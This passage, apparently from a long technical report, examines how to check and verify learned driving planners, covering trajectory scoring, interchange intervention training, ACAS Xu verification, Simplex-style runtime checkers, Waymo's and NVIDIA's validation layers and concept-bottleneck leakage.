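summed over all rules and candidates. The student never receives the true positions, so it has to learn from sensor data which paths would end in a collision. When the car drives, it takes the candidate with the lowest cost,

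−[w₁ log s_human + w₂ log s_collision + w₃ log s_area + w₄ log(5s_time + 2s_comfort + 5s_progress)].

An assessor can check these scores against known answers. In the stopped-vehicle scene, for example, every candidate that is still moving after 30 m in the lane should have a collision score near zero. The simulator can supply the right answer for thousands of candidates per scene, so accuracy is easy to measure. The scores also affect the driving in a known way, because engineers wrote the formula that combines them.

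Under this formula, a predicted collision doesn't rule a candidate out. Li and colleagues found that the best weights usually lay between 0.1 and 1 for w₂ and between 1 and 10 for w₄. With w₂ = 0.1 and w₄ = 10, a candidate that carries on can beat one that brakes, even with a collision score of 0.01. That score multiplies the candidate's overall merit (the exponential of the negative cost) by 0.01^0.1, or about 0.63. But if its bracketed sum is 9.5 against 8.5 for braking, its merit is also multiplied by (9.5/8.5)¹⁰, or about three. With the other scores equal, the car would choose a path that its own network rates as almost certain to crash. The time-to-collision score would normally be low too and prevent this, but an assessor should ask for a hard limit instead of relying on that.

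The scores are also limited as checkpoints because they describe consequences. If the network gives a high score to a path through the stopped vehicle, the assessor knows that it erred, but not whether it missed the vehicle or misjudged its position. The network also outputs detected objects, but the part that scores trajectories uses embeddings instead of that object list. Because the benchmark's traffic doesn't react to the car, a good collision score is little evidence about whether a driver behind might have to brake. Li and colleagues left out a sixth rule, on driving direction, because of an implementation problem, so there is no score for whether the car would drive on the wrong side of the road.

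The version trained on separate scores also performed better, scoring 83.0 out of 100, against 80.2 for a version trained only on the overall benchmark score. Checking candidates against the network's own detected objects raised a comparable planner's score by only 0.2 points. The best combination of three models scored 91.0, compared with 89.1 for a rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the scene, although Li and colleagues warn that the rule-based planner's official implementation may contain errors.

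Later work by overlapping teams continues this approach. *Vault* (2026) cites Generalized Trajectory Scoring (2025) and Hydra-MDP++ (2025), which still distills from experts. *CRAFT* (2026) cites DriveSuprim, which aims to select more precisely among candidates.

### Interchange intervention training

Hydra-MDP's scores influence the car because engineers wrote the last step by hand. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to train this kind of influence into learned layers. The method, interchange intervention training, needs a teacher with named variables, and someone must choose which of the student's activations should correspond to each variable. A driving pipeline could be the teacher. In the running example, where the car travels at 15 m/s, one training step would go as follows.

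1. Choose a base scene with a stopped vehicle at 40 m and a source scene with one at 20 m.
2. Run the pipeline on the base scene, but replace its distance of 40 m with the 20 m from the source scene. Since 20 m is less than 26.25 m, the pipeline brakes. (It is too late to stop, but braking is still right.)
3. Run the student on the source image and save the activations assigned to distance.
4. Run the student on the base image, overwrite its distance activations with the saved ones, and let the later layers finish the calculation.
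5. Compare the student's action with the pipeline's, and adjust the student's parameters to reduce the difference.

A student that brakes on time to contact would still calculate 40/15, or about 2.7 s, and carry on. The loss would then push it towards using the distance activations. The correction in step 5 reaches the early layers by two routes, through the source image and through the base image, so training also improves how the network fills in those activations. Developers combine this with ordinary training, using the total loss

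L = L_task + λL_IIT,

as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes it. That paper also describes swaps that should change nothing. For example, the source scene could have a vehicle of another colour at the same 40 m. If the action changes after the swap, the distance activations also carry colour, and training can correct this leakage.

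Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the teacher's variables correctly describe how the student reaches its output. Driving has too many pairs to check, since a million scenes make a trillion pairs, but a random sample can still bound the failure rate. By the 3/n rule used for test miles, 3,000 random swaps without an error would put that bound at about one in 1,000 for swaps drawn the same way.

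The smallest example shows how a network can give the right answer for every input and still have the wrong structure. The network should answer "true" only when both its inputs are true. It adds two internal numbers, one for each input, and checks whether the total exceeds 1. When both inputs are true, the numbers are 0.50 and 0.55, and the network correctly answers "true". It also answers correctly for the other three input combinations. But each number includes a contribution of 0.05 from the other number's input. Suppose we swap in the first number from the case (true, false), which is 0.45, and the second from (false, true), which is 0.50. Both numbers still represent true inputs, but they total 0.95, so the network answers "false". Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 (81.25%) give the right answer. One training step raised this to 100% without changing the network's answers when nothing is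 swapped.

### Results with digits, grid worlds and sentences

The larger experiments compare interchange training with the main alternative, training readable outputs from the same activations. In one task, the network sees four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the others it should report. The test contains combinations that do not appear in the training data.

| Training | Right answers on the test | Right answers after swaps |
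|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| With readable outputs | 0% | 20.5% |
| With extra images made by exchanging digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| With interchange interventions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| With interchange interventions and readable outputs | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Adding readable outputs alone did not help here, which is consistent with UniAD's results with separate branches. The outputs helped once interchange training had made the network use the activations they were decoded from. An assessor would also want readable outputs alongside interchange training, which doesn't itself provide a decoder that converts activations into metres.

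A second task is closer to driving. The network receives a command and a small grid world, and has to steer a figure to an object. Geiger and colleagues assigned half of a 100-number internal state to the vertical distance and half to the horizontal distance. The results were much weaker than on the first task. For objects whose kind and size had not been combined in the training data, interchange training with readable outputs gave the right sequence of moves after 75% of swaps, against 36% for ordinary training. For targets in a direction left out of training, the figures were 12% and 0%. A checkpoint that influences the action as intended in familiar scenes may therefore not do so in the unfamiliar scenes that most worry a safety assessor.

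In a third task, on logical relations between sentences, training on extra data gave perfect accuracy on the test set but very low accuracy after swaps, so test accuracy did not show whether the network used the intended variable. Interchange training brought both accuracies close to 100%.

Researchers have since applied the method in medicine, for instance to predict the blood sugar of people with type 1 diabetes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that assigning the variables to different parts of the network can change the results. There seems to be no published study applying the method to driving.

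Driving would make that assignment harder. In the digit task it worked only when Geiger and colleagues assigned each digit to the part of an early layer directly above it, but a stopped vehicle can appear anywhere in an image, and the number of vehicles changes. UniAD's object queries would be a natural place to assign vehicles, since each query follows one object. But UniAD's planner also uses the bird's-eye-view grid, which would still show the vehicle at 40 m after a swap. Training would have to teach the planner to follow the query and ignore the grid, and the planner could then lose the ability to respond to vehicles that the tracker has missed.

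### ACAS Xu, from a table to 45 networks

In aviation, engineers distilled a readable system and others then proved properties of the result. The system, ACAS Xu, helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its horizontal logic is a table that scores five advisories: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Seven named inputs select the table entry: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

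Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compress the table into a network that needs only 2.4 MB. Even after heavy thinning, the table covers 120 million situations and takes up over 2 GB, which is too large for older certified avionics, where the limit is about 120 MB.

The network learned the table's scores for all five advisories, not just the best one. Training with plain squared error made the scores accurate but often changed their order, because the best two advisories tend to have similar scores. The network kept the table's turn advisory in only 72% to 74% of cases. Increasing the penalty whenever the network scored the best advisory too low or another one too high raised this to between 90% and 94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency,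 partly because it smooths out the jumps between table entries. But it still gave a different advisory in 6% to 10% of the situations where the table orders a turn, so an assessor can't assume that a property of the table holds for the network.

Engineers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time to loss of vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has 300 hidden units. All 45 together take up less than 3 MB.

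Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked these networks with Reluplex, a solver that searches for an input that violates a stated property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the specified range. Each hidden unit in the networks is a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With every unit fixed in one of these two states, the network is a set of linear equations that a standard method, simplex, can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try one by one. Reluplex extends simplex so that it can leave most units undecided, repair inconsistencies as they arise, and try both states only for units that need repeated repair.

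Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. They proved for 42 networks that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead in the specified conditions. For one network, they also proved that it advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Proving another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" with a distant and slower intruder, took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the attempts for four others timed out.

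One property that failed required that, with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should either repeat that advisory or report "clear of conflict". The solver found an input where the network did neither and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain. Another property failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property too strict. They also acknowledge that the proofs fall short of a full guarantee because they rely on rounded computer arithmetic.

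### Collisions despite the proofs

Each of these properties concerns a single advisory. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines whether following the advisories over time avoids a collision. Bak and Tran started from every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same altitude, and worked backwards a second at a time to find the earlier states that could lead there. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks.

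They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even so, they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, allow a collision. When they limited the aircraft's own speed more tightly, they could prove the rounded version safe. The finding concerns an early prototype, but it applies to checkpoints generally. Every input had a clear meaning and many single-step properties held, but those properties were not enough to guarantee that the aircraft would avoid a collision.

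Closed-loop proof is possible for some networks of this kind. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites earlier proofs for HCAS and VCAS, two open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. It also develops a hybrid that stores the original table's entries for regions where the network can't be trusted. The system first checks whether the current situation falls in one of these regions. If so, it uses the stored entry, and if not, it uses the network.

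### Why camera images resist the same treatment

Katz and colleagues could write down what they wanted to prove because each input was a named quantity. They could express "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" as a range for each of five numbers. Conditions like this can't be translated into input ranges for a camera network. The student in *Learning by Cheating* takes in an image of 384 by 160 pixels with three colours, or 184,320 numbers, and nobody can specify ranges for those numbers that cover all images of a stopped vehicle at 30 m and no others.

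The small number of inputs also keeps the search manageable. Ten values for each of five inputs make 100,000 combinations, which a computer can try one by one. Even the small digit images that researchers use as a test case have 784 inputs, as *MUC-G4* (2025) notes, and ten values for each would make 10⁷⁸⁴ combinations. A solver doesn't have to try them all, but larger networks have more hidden units, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of cases a solver may have to explore grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Tools have improved a great deal, and the rules of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allow 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days. But ACAS Xu networks still have only 300 hidden units. Ghalan and colleagues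 could prove a property of a larger steering network because they let only the strength of the fog vary at each camera position.

For driving, this suggests dividing the proof at a checkpoint. If a distilled planner receives only an object list, the car's speed and the route, engineers can state properties in terms of those inputs and try to prove them. A perception contract would have to cover the step from images to the object list. Twenty objects with five fields each make 100 inputs, so verifying the planner alone would still be much harder than verifying ACAS Xu. If the planner also receives embeddings, the named inputs no longer determine its output, and the proof fails.

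### Student models at Waymo and NVIDIA

Waymo adapts its foundation model into large teacher models for driving, simulation and evaluating drives, and distils each into a smaller student. The driving teacher is too big to run in the car in real time. Waymo says it gives the student in the car a matching structure in order to get the most out of distillation. That structure would also be useful for assurance, because engineers could run teacher and student on the same scene and compare their object lists as well as their trajectories. Waymo doesn't state which quantities its distillation loss compares, or how closely the two lists agree.

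NVIDIA plans a much larger reduction for Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model that can explain its decisions in words. Distillation and quantization will shrink it from 34 billion parameters to about two billion for use in cars, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a Japanese account of a talk by NVIDIA's Matt Cragun. Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. If one activation held a distance between 0 and 100 m, 8 bits would record it in steps of about 0.4 m and 4 bits in steps of about 6.7 m. The rounding error with 4 bits could reach 3.3 m, nearly all of the 3.75 m margin in the stopped-vehicle example. Networks usually spread such information over many activations, so the real loss may be much smaller, but it has to be measured.

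Reinforcement learning after distillation carries a similar risk. Waymo trains its driving model this way in simulation. If the reward depends only on how the car drives, nothing in the training ensures that a distance estimate stays accurate or that the planner keeps using it.

There seem to be no published tests of whether checkpoints survive these steps. *MUC-G4* comes closest. It verifies networks again after compression, but it works with ACAS Xu and small digit images and checks the relation between inputs and outputs. A test for driving would be straightforward. Before and after each step, engineers could measure the error of the decoded distance on the same labelled scenes, then repeat the same swaps between scenes at 40 m and 20 m and count how often the car brakes when it should. If the student drives as well as before but brakes after fewer of the swaps, it has lost part of its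 checkpoint.

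## Independent checks on the proposed trajectory

A developer who can't tell whether a checkpoint survived distillation could stop relying on checkpoints inside the planner. The planner can stay opaque if a simpler mechanism checks every trajectory it proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. The assessor then has to verify only this runtime check and the replacement. Waymo and NVIDIA both place such a mechanism between a learned planner and the vehicle's controls. But the check needs its own information about the road, so it has many of the same problems as checkpoints, on a smaller scale.

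### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It combines an advanced controller that performs well but is unverifiable, a simple, verifiable fallback, and a rule for switching between them. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the car safe from there on. The advanced controller may act only if its action leads to another recoverable state; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

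*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for a proof of safety. The test applied to each action must reject every unsafe one, though it may also reject some safe ones. The system must start in a recoverable state. The fallback must always have a safe action available, and taking it must leave another safe action available. The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works.

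In the stopped-vehicle example, a car at 15 m/s is in a recoverable state if it is at least 26.25 m from the stopped vehicle. If the rule runs ten times a second, the car covers 1.5 m between checks. At 28 m the planner may continue, because 26.5 m will remain at the next check. At 27 m only 25.5 m would remain, so the fallback brakes immediately.

### A rule for safe following distance

Mobileye's formal rules for safe distance can serve as a switching rule in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published them in 2017 as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. For a car that follows another, RSS assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car first accelerates through its whole reaction time and then brakes only moderately. The rear car must keep at least the distance

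d_min = max{0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − u²/(2b_max)},

where v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_min is the braking the rear car can be relied on to achieve, and b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

Take v = 15 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If the front car also drives at 15 m/s, then

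d_min = 7.5 + 0.25 + 16²/12 − 15²/16 ≈ 15.0 m.

If the front car has stopped, the last term is zero and d_min is about 29.1 m. That is 2.8 m more than the car needed in the earlier example, because RSS allows for the acceleration.

The check relies on perception for the gap and the front car's speed, and on a sensor for the car's own speed. If perception reports the stopped vehicle as moving at 15 m/s, the check allows the car to approach to within 15.0 m. Even if the car holds its speed during the reaction time and then brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the vehicle at about 42 km/h. Smaller errors do less harm because u is squared in the formula. A false report of 5 m/s lowers the threshold by only 1.6 m, to 27.5 m, which is still enough to stop if the car holds its speed during the reaction time. But if perception misses the vehicle, the check has no gap to compare with d_min and approves the trajectory.

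Even with an opaque planner, the checker needs accurate checkpoints that cover everything its rule depends on, which here includes the state of the road surface. If the road allows only 5 m/s² of braking, the required distance rises to 33.4 m. The checker has two advantages over a structured end-to-end network. It uses its inputs as intended because engineers wrote the formula, and it needs fewer of them. A following-distance rule, for example, doesn't require a prediction of what a bird intends to do.

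### Giving the checker its own perception

Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of the same researchers as *Synergistic Simplex*, gives the checker a separate obstacle detector. This detector applies a geometric algorithm to lidar data and uses no neural network. It registers that something is there without classifying it. For an obstacle of height y at distance x, the researchers derived a condition that guarantees detection,

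y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, the detector is certain to register an obstacle 0.4 m high only within 20 m. To stop in that distance, with the usual reaction time and braking, the car may drive at no more than about 12.8 m/s (46 km/h). The guarantee thus also gives the car a speed limit, which an average detection score can't do.

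Perception Simplex is overly cautious because it treats any obstacle in view as if it were in the car's lane and can respond only with a full stop. Synergistic Simplex lets the checker use some outputs of the learned driving system, although safety standards normally prohibit this. Bansal and colleagues decide which outputs are allowed by drawing the system as a graph whose arrows show how faults spread. A checker that monitors obstacle detection may use lane detection, because neither function feeds the other. But it may not use anything upstream of the obstacle detector, because a single fault there could disable both the detector and its checker.

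The tests used the CARLA simulator and TransFuser++, an end-to-end network that also outputs lanes and objects. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers replayed driving actions recorded on an empty road. Each system had ten runs with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten with an obstacle close beside it.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane | Average time for completed routes |
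|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Before taking over, the new design can also send the planner the constraint its trajectory broke and request a new trajectory. TransFuser++ can't accept such constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested this with a different planner in the nuPlan simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. If an end-to-end driving network can't accept corrections, the checker has to override it.

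These results cover only clear weather, stationary obstacles and roads with no other traffic. The proof assumes working sensors and correct lane detection, and it would not apply to the pedestrian in Tempe, who was walking across the road. TransFuser++'s lane and obstacle outputs count as independent because neither feeds the other, but one network computes both from the same camera and lidar data, so a fault in any layers they share could corrupt both.

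### Argus in simulated traffic

In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a runtime check among moving vehicles. Argus predicts the motion of its own car and the surrounding traffic over the next three seconds, and enlarges the predicted outlines to allow for errors, up to double size for other vehicles. A rule-based fallback takes control if four of the last five evaluations detect a coming collision or a missed stop signal, or if the car has stalled. The fallback plots a path around obstacles and sets the speed with a car-following formula. The network regains control after 20 consecutive evaluations without a hazard.

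Wang and colleagues added Argus to three end-to-end networks and ran them on 220 routes in CARLA. The figures for UniAD, the structured network described earlier, are typical of the three.

| Version | Routes completed without a violation | Driving score (of 100) | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD alone | 14.1% | 44.6 | 10.7 |
| With Argus, using camera perception | 39.6% | 68.6 | 4.9 |
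| With Argus, using the simulator's true positions | 52.3% | 75.9 | 3.9 |

The headline average improvement of 150% in driving score is misleading because it is the mean of 54% on these routes and 247% on 20 much longer ones. On the longer routes, scores rose from below 1 to about 2 at best and no version completed a route without a violation, so the 54% is more informative.

In the last row, the check had no perception errors and the car still collided almost four times per kilometre, so better perception alone would not have made this check safe. Wang and colleagues offer a formal guarantee, but it assumes accurate perception and vehicle dynamics. For the fallback, the guarantee is only that the car won't stall or run into whatever is ahead.

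The monitor's speed is also a concern. With camera perception, each evaluation takes about 365 milliseconds, mostly to reconstruct the surroundings. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the monitor runs alongside the planner and finishes sooner than UniAD does. But four consecutive evaluations take about 1.5 s. In that time a car at 15 m/s travels 22 m, and the stopped vehicle in the running example is only 30 m away.

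### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo disclosed in December 2025 that its cars have a separate validation layer, and gave more detail in August 2026. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls the layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo had found pure end-to-end driving not safe enough for a service as large as its own. He argued that even the best AI models hallucinate, and a mistake on the road can't be fixed by reloading the page. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour its head start over newer rivals such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi. Waymo's experience gives the claim some weight, but it comes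 without a numerical safety threshold or test results, so outsiders can't check it.

Waymo's layer also differs from Simplex, which works because its checker is simple enough to verify. Waymo describes its layer as "AI-based", with techniques that include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A learned checker may recognise dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, but the assessor then has a second learned system to evaluate. According to Waymo's earlier description, the part of the model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo doesn't explain how far the layer relies on these signals. If it relies on them heavily, a fault in that part of the model could produce both a bad trajectory and the signal that approves it.

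### NVIDIA's choice between two stacks

According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), Matt Cragun of NVIDIA described an arbitration layer that evaluates trajectories from a classical stack and a reasoning stack in real time and selects one. An NVIDIA product diagram (2025) shows the controls receiving either a "validated" end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. NVIDIA says its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end stack for core driving with a parallel classical safety stack, and claims that the pair provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

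A second full system can offer a better alternative than an emergency stop, but it requires a rule for when the two systems disagree. Suppose the classical stack reports a stopped vehicle and the end-to-end stack doesn't. An arbiter that always chooses the more cautious trajectory will miss the vehicle only when both stacks miss it, but it will also act on false alarms from either one. If each stack brakes needlessly once per 1,000 km, at different times, the car will brake needlessly twice over that distance. An arbiter designed to identify which stack is right will brake less often, but it needs its own evidence about the road. In its descriptions, NVIDIA doesn't explain how the arbiter chooses.

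### When the planner and the checker fail together

The benefit of any of these designs depends on how often the checker fails in the same scenes as the planner. The following numbers are invented. Let the planner propose an unsafe trajectory in 1 of 10,000 scenes, and let the checker miss 1% of those. If the two fail independently, an unsafe trajectory gets through at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶,

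or once in a million scenes. Now suppose that a tenth of the planner's failures have a cause that also blinds the checker, such as glare in a camera that both use. The checker misses all of those and 1% of the rest, so the rate becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁵,

which is about eleven times higher. A better checker hardly helps. If it misses only 0.1% of the remaining failures instead of 1%, the rate falls from 1.09 to 1.01 in 100,000. To bring it down substantially, engineers have to reduce the shared causes, for instance by giving the checker different sensors.

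The assessor also can't find the shared fraction by testing the checker on ordinary scenes. In this example, the checker would miss about 1% of hazards in a general test but 10.9% of the hazards that the planner gets wrong. The assessor therefore needs to test the checker on scenes where the planner fails. If the planner fails in one of every 10,000 scenes, collecting 300 failures takes three million scenes. Mobileye's argument for separate modules had the same difficulty with its camera and radar.

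Retraining the planner on every trajectory that the checker rejects can make the problem worse, because the planner's remaining failures will tend to be ones that the checker approves. The car may be safer overall, but the checker's original test results will overstate how much protection it adds.

### Needless braking, unsafe fallbacks and unnamed hazards

When danger is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose the hypothetical checker also rejects 1 in 1,000 safe trajectories. In a million scenes with independent failures, it catches 99 of the planner's 100 unsafe trajectories and rejects about 1,000 safe ones, so roughly nine in ten interventions are needless. Only about 36% of Argus's takeovers were unnecessary, but the benchmark's designers had filled its routes with hazards. On ordinary roads, the needless share would probably be much higher.

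More caution can also make the driving worse. Wang and colleagues tested Argus with UniAD on only ten routes, varying how much Argus enlarged the predicted outlines. Without enlargement, Argus caught two thirds of the dangers, and the driving score was 77.5. With the standard enlargement, it caught all of them, and the score rose to 83.6. With a larger one it also did, but more than half of its takeovers were unnecessary, and the score fell to 63.9. Developers will be tempted to weaken a check that interrupts the drive too often, much as Uber suppressed braking in its Tempe car.

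Braking can also cause a collision. If a driver 20 m behind is also travelling at 15 m/s, takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard, that driver will hit the car, having covered 22.5 m before starting to brake. Simplex requires a fallback that is safe from every recoverable state, but on a busy motorway stopping and continuing may both be unsafe. In Argus, the car with UniAD had 12.3 collisions per kilometre on the ten test routes when the fallback used only the basic car-following formula. Adding route changes and a wider choice of objects to respond to eliminated these collisions. However, the improved fallback's formula uses a braking value of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road, so a real car might not be able to follow its speed plan.

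A rule-based check also can't reject a trajectory for a danger that its rules leave out. Argus checks for collisions, stop signals and stalling, but Wang and colleagues note that it doesn't cover illegal U-turns, roads closed at certain hours, sensor faults or delays in the controls. Some of these would be easy to add, but others are hard to put into a rule. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, a check limited to physics and traffic law could let the car drive past the fire if the vision-language model fails to detect it.

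## Whether the driving decision uses the checkpoint

A runtime check uses the object list as intended because engineers wrote its formula. In a learned planner, training determines how strongly the trajectory depends on the list, and that dependence may be very weak. The network can then report every stopped vehicle correctly but brake for some other reason, or fail to brake. Researchers have studied this problem closely in image classification, where the checkpoint is a short list of named values and the output is a single grade or label.

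### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that predict named concepts and then compute the answer from those concepts alone. One part, g, turns the input x into concept values ĉ, and a second part, f, turns those values into the answer:

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)).

In one task, the input is a knee x-ray, the ten concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. In the other, the input is a photograph of a bird, the 112 concepts describe features such as wing colour, and the answer is one of 200 species. In driving, the concepts would be the object list and the answer would be the trajectory.

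Koh and colleagues trained these networks in three ways. *Independent* training teaches g to predict the concepts and teaches f to answer from the true concepts, so f first receives g's predictions when the network is in use. *Sequential* training teaches g first and then trains f on g's predictions, which lets f adapt to g's usual errors. *Joint* training adjusts both at once to minimise

L_answer + λL_concepts,

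the same trade-off that a structured end-to-end network makes between planning and its readable stages.

| Network | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No named concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts as a side output | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not worsen performance on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. In return, it lets people correct the network. If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can overwrite that value and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true ones. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. If the concepts are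 only a side output, correcting them has no effect, because the answer doesn't depend on them.

Some bottleneck networks also responded badly to corrections. On the x-rays, when λ was only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. Simplifying f to a single linear layer made corrections less effective, although concept and answer accuracy had been similar beforehand. Koh and colleagues conclude that these accuracies alone can't establish how well a network will respond to a correction. An assessor therefore can't infer from a driving network's good detection and driving scores that its driving depends on its detections.

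### Correct values that carry extra information

Leakage can cause true values to make an answer worse. Suppose a driving network reports the probability that there is a vehicle ahead, and an assessor counts anything above 0.5 as a yes. During joint training, the network might learn to output 0.99 for a vehicle on a dry road and 0.90 for one on a wet road, and the planner might learn to brake earlier at 0.90. The checkpoint is right in both cases and the car stops on both surfaces, but the value now also encodes whether the road is wet.

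If an engineer then corrects 0.90 to the true value, 1, the planner treats the road as dry. The car starts its response 26.25 m from the stopped vehicle, but it needs 30 m to stop because the surface allows only 5 m/s² of braking. It hits the vehicle at about 22 km/h.

Studies of concept bottlenecks have reported leakage since at least 2021. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same x-ray and bird tasks and cautioned that its results depend heavily on λ. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that improves its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Because leakage doesn't directly affect a network's performance, ordinary tests can miss it.

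One remedy is to round each value before passing it on. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes networks that round each concept to yes or no before computing the answer. In the example, 0.90 and 0.99 would both become 1, so the difference between them could no longer convey the road surface. A distance needs finer steps, and rounding it to the nearest half metre adds an error of at most 0.25 m, which the 3.75 m margin can absorb. The choice between neighbouring steps could still carry a little extra information.

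Independent training is another defence. The planner never receives the network's own values during training, so it can't learn to read extra information from them. It also can't adapt to perception errors, which may explain part of the higher error rate on the birds. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with a vector rather than a single number, which can improve accuracy but, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, may increase leakage. In the braking example, the simplest remedy is to give the road surface its own field, since the planner needs that information and it leaked because the checkpoint had no field for it.

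### How researchers measure leakage

Most recent measures use mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the network's version of it, and Y the correct answer. In the braking example, take a set of scenes that all contain a vehicle ahead, half of them on wet roads, and let Y be whether the car should brake early or late. The true concept is always 1, so it reveals nothing about Y. The predicted value reveals the road surface and so provides one bit. The leakage is therefore one bit.

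These estimates are not yet robust. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested their measure mostly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier they used to estimate the information. Leakage would be harder to estimate for an object list with 20 vehicles and five fields per vehicle, because the extra information could be spread over many combinations of fields.

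A low leakage score also doesn't show that the network uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, each trained once. Concept-to-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and only 0.002 for a design called ECBM. But ECBM's score was low because it computes its answer from the image and not from its concepts. A side output would get a low score for the same reason.

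### What PARA-Drive connected and disconnected

Hu and colleagues found that connecting UniAD's stages to the planner improved its planning. In *PARA-Drive* (2024), Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues rebuilt that network so they could switch its modules and connections on or off, and they reached a rather different conclusion. They also corrected the scoring, which had been so coarse that it registered collisions in 0.38% of the human drivers' recorded paths.

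UniAD planned better without two of its connections: the one from mapping to motion forecasting, and the final step that pushes the trajectory away from occupied cells. The average collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.13%, and the average distance from the human path fell from 0.83 m to 0.53 m. Hu and colleagues had credited the final step with reducing collisions, but Weng and colleagues found that it often produced zigzag paths near several objects. Making the trajectory depend on a checkpoint therefore doesn't guarantee better driving.

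Weng and colleagues then varied how the planner learns about the scene.

| What the planner receives about the scene | Collision rate | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|
| Bird's-eye-view grid and motion-forecast embeddings | 0.13% | 0.53 m |
| Grid alone | 0.20% | 0.57 m |
| Motion-forecast embeddings alone | 0.14% | 0.54 m |
| Decoded boxes alone | 0.97% | 1.10 m |
| Nothing except the navigation command | 5.88% | 4.66 m |

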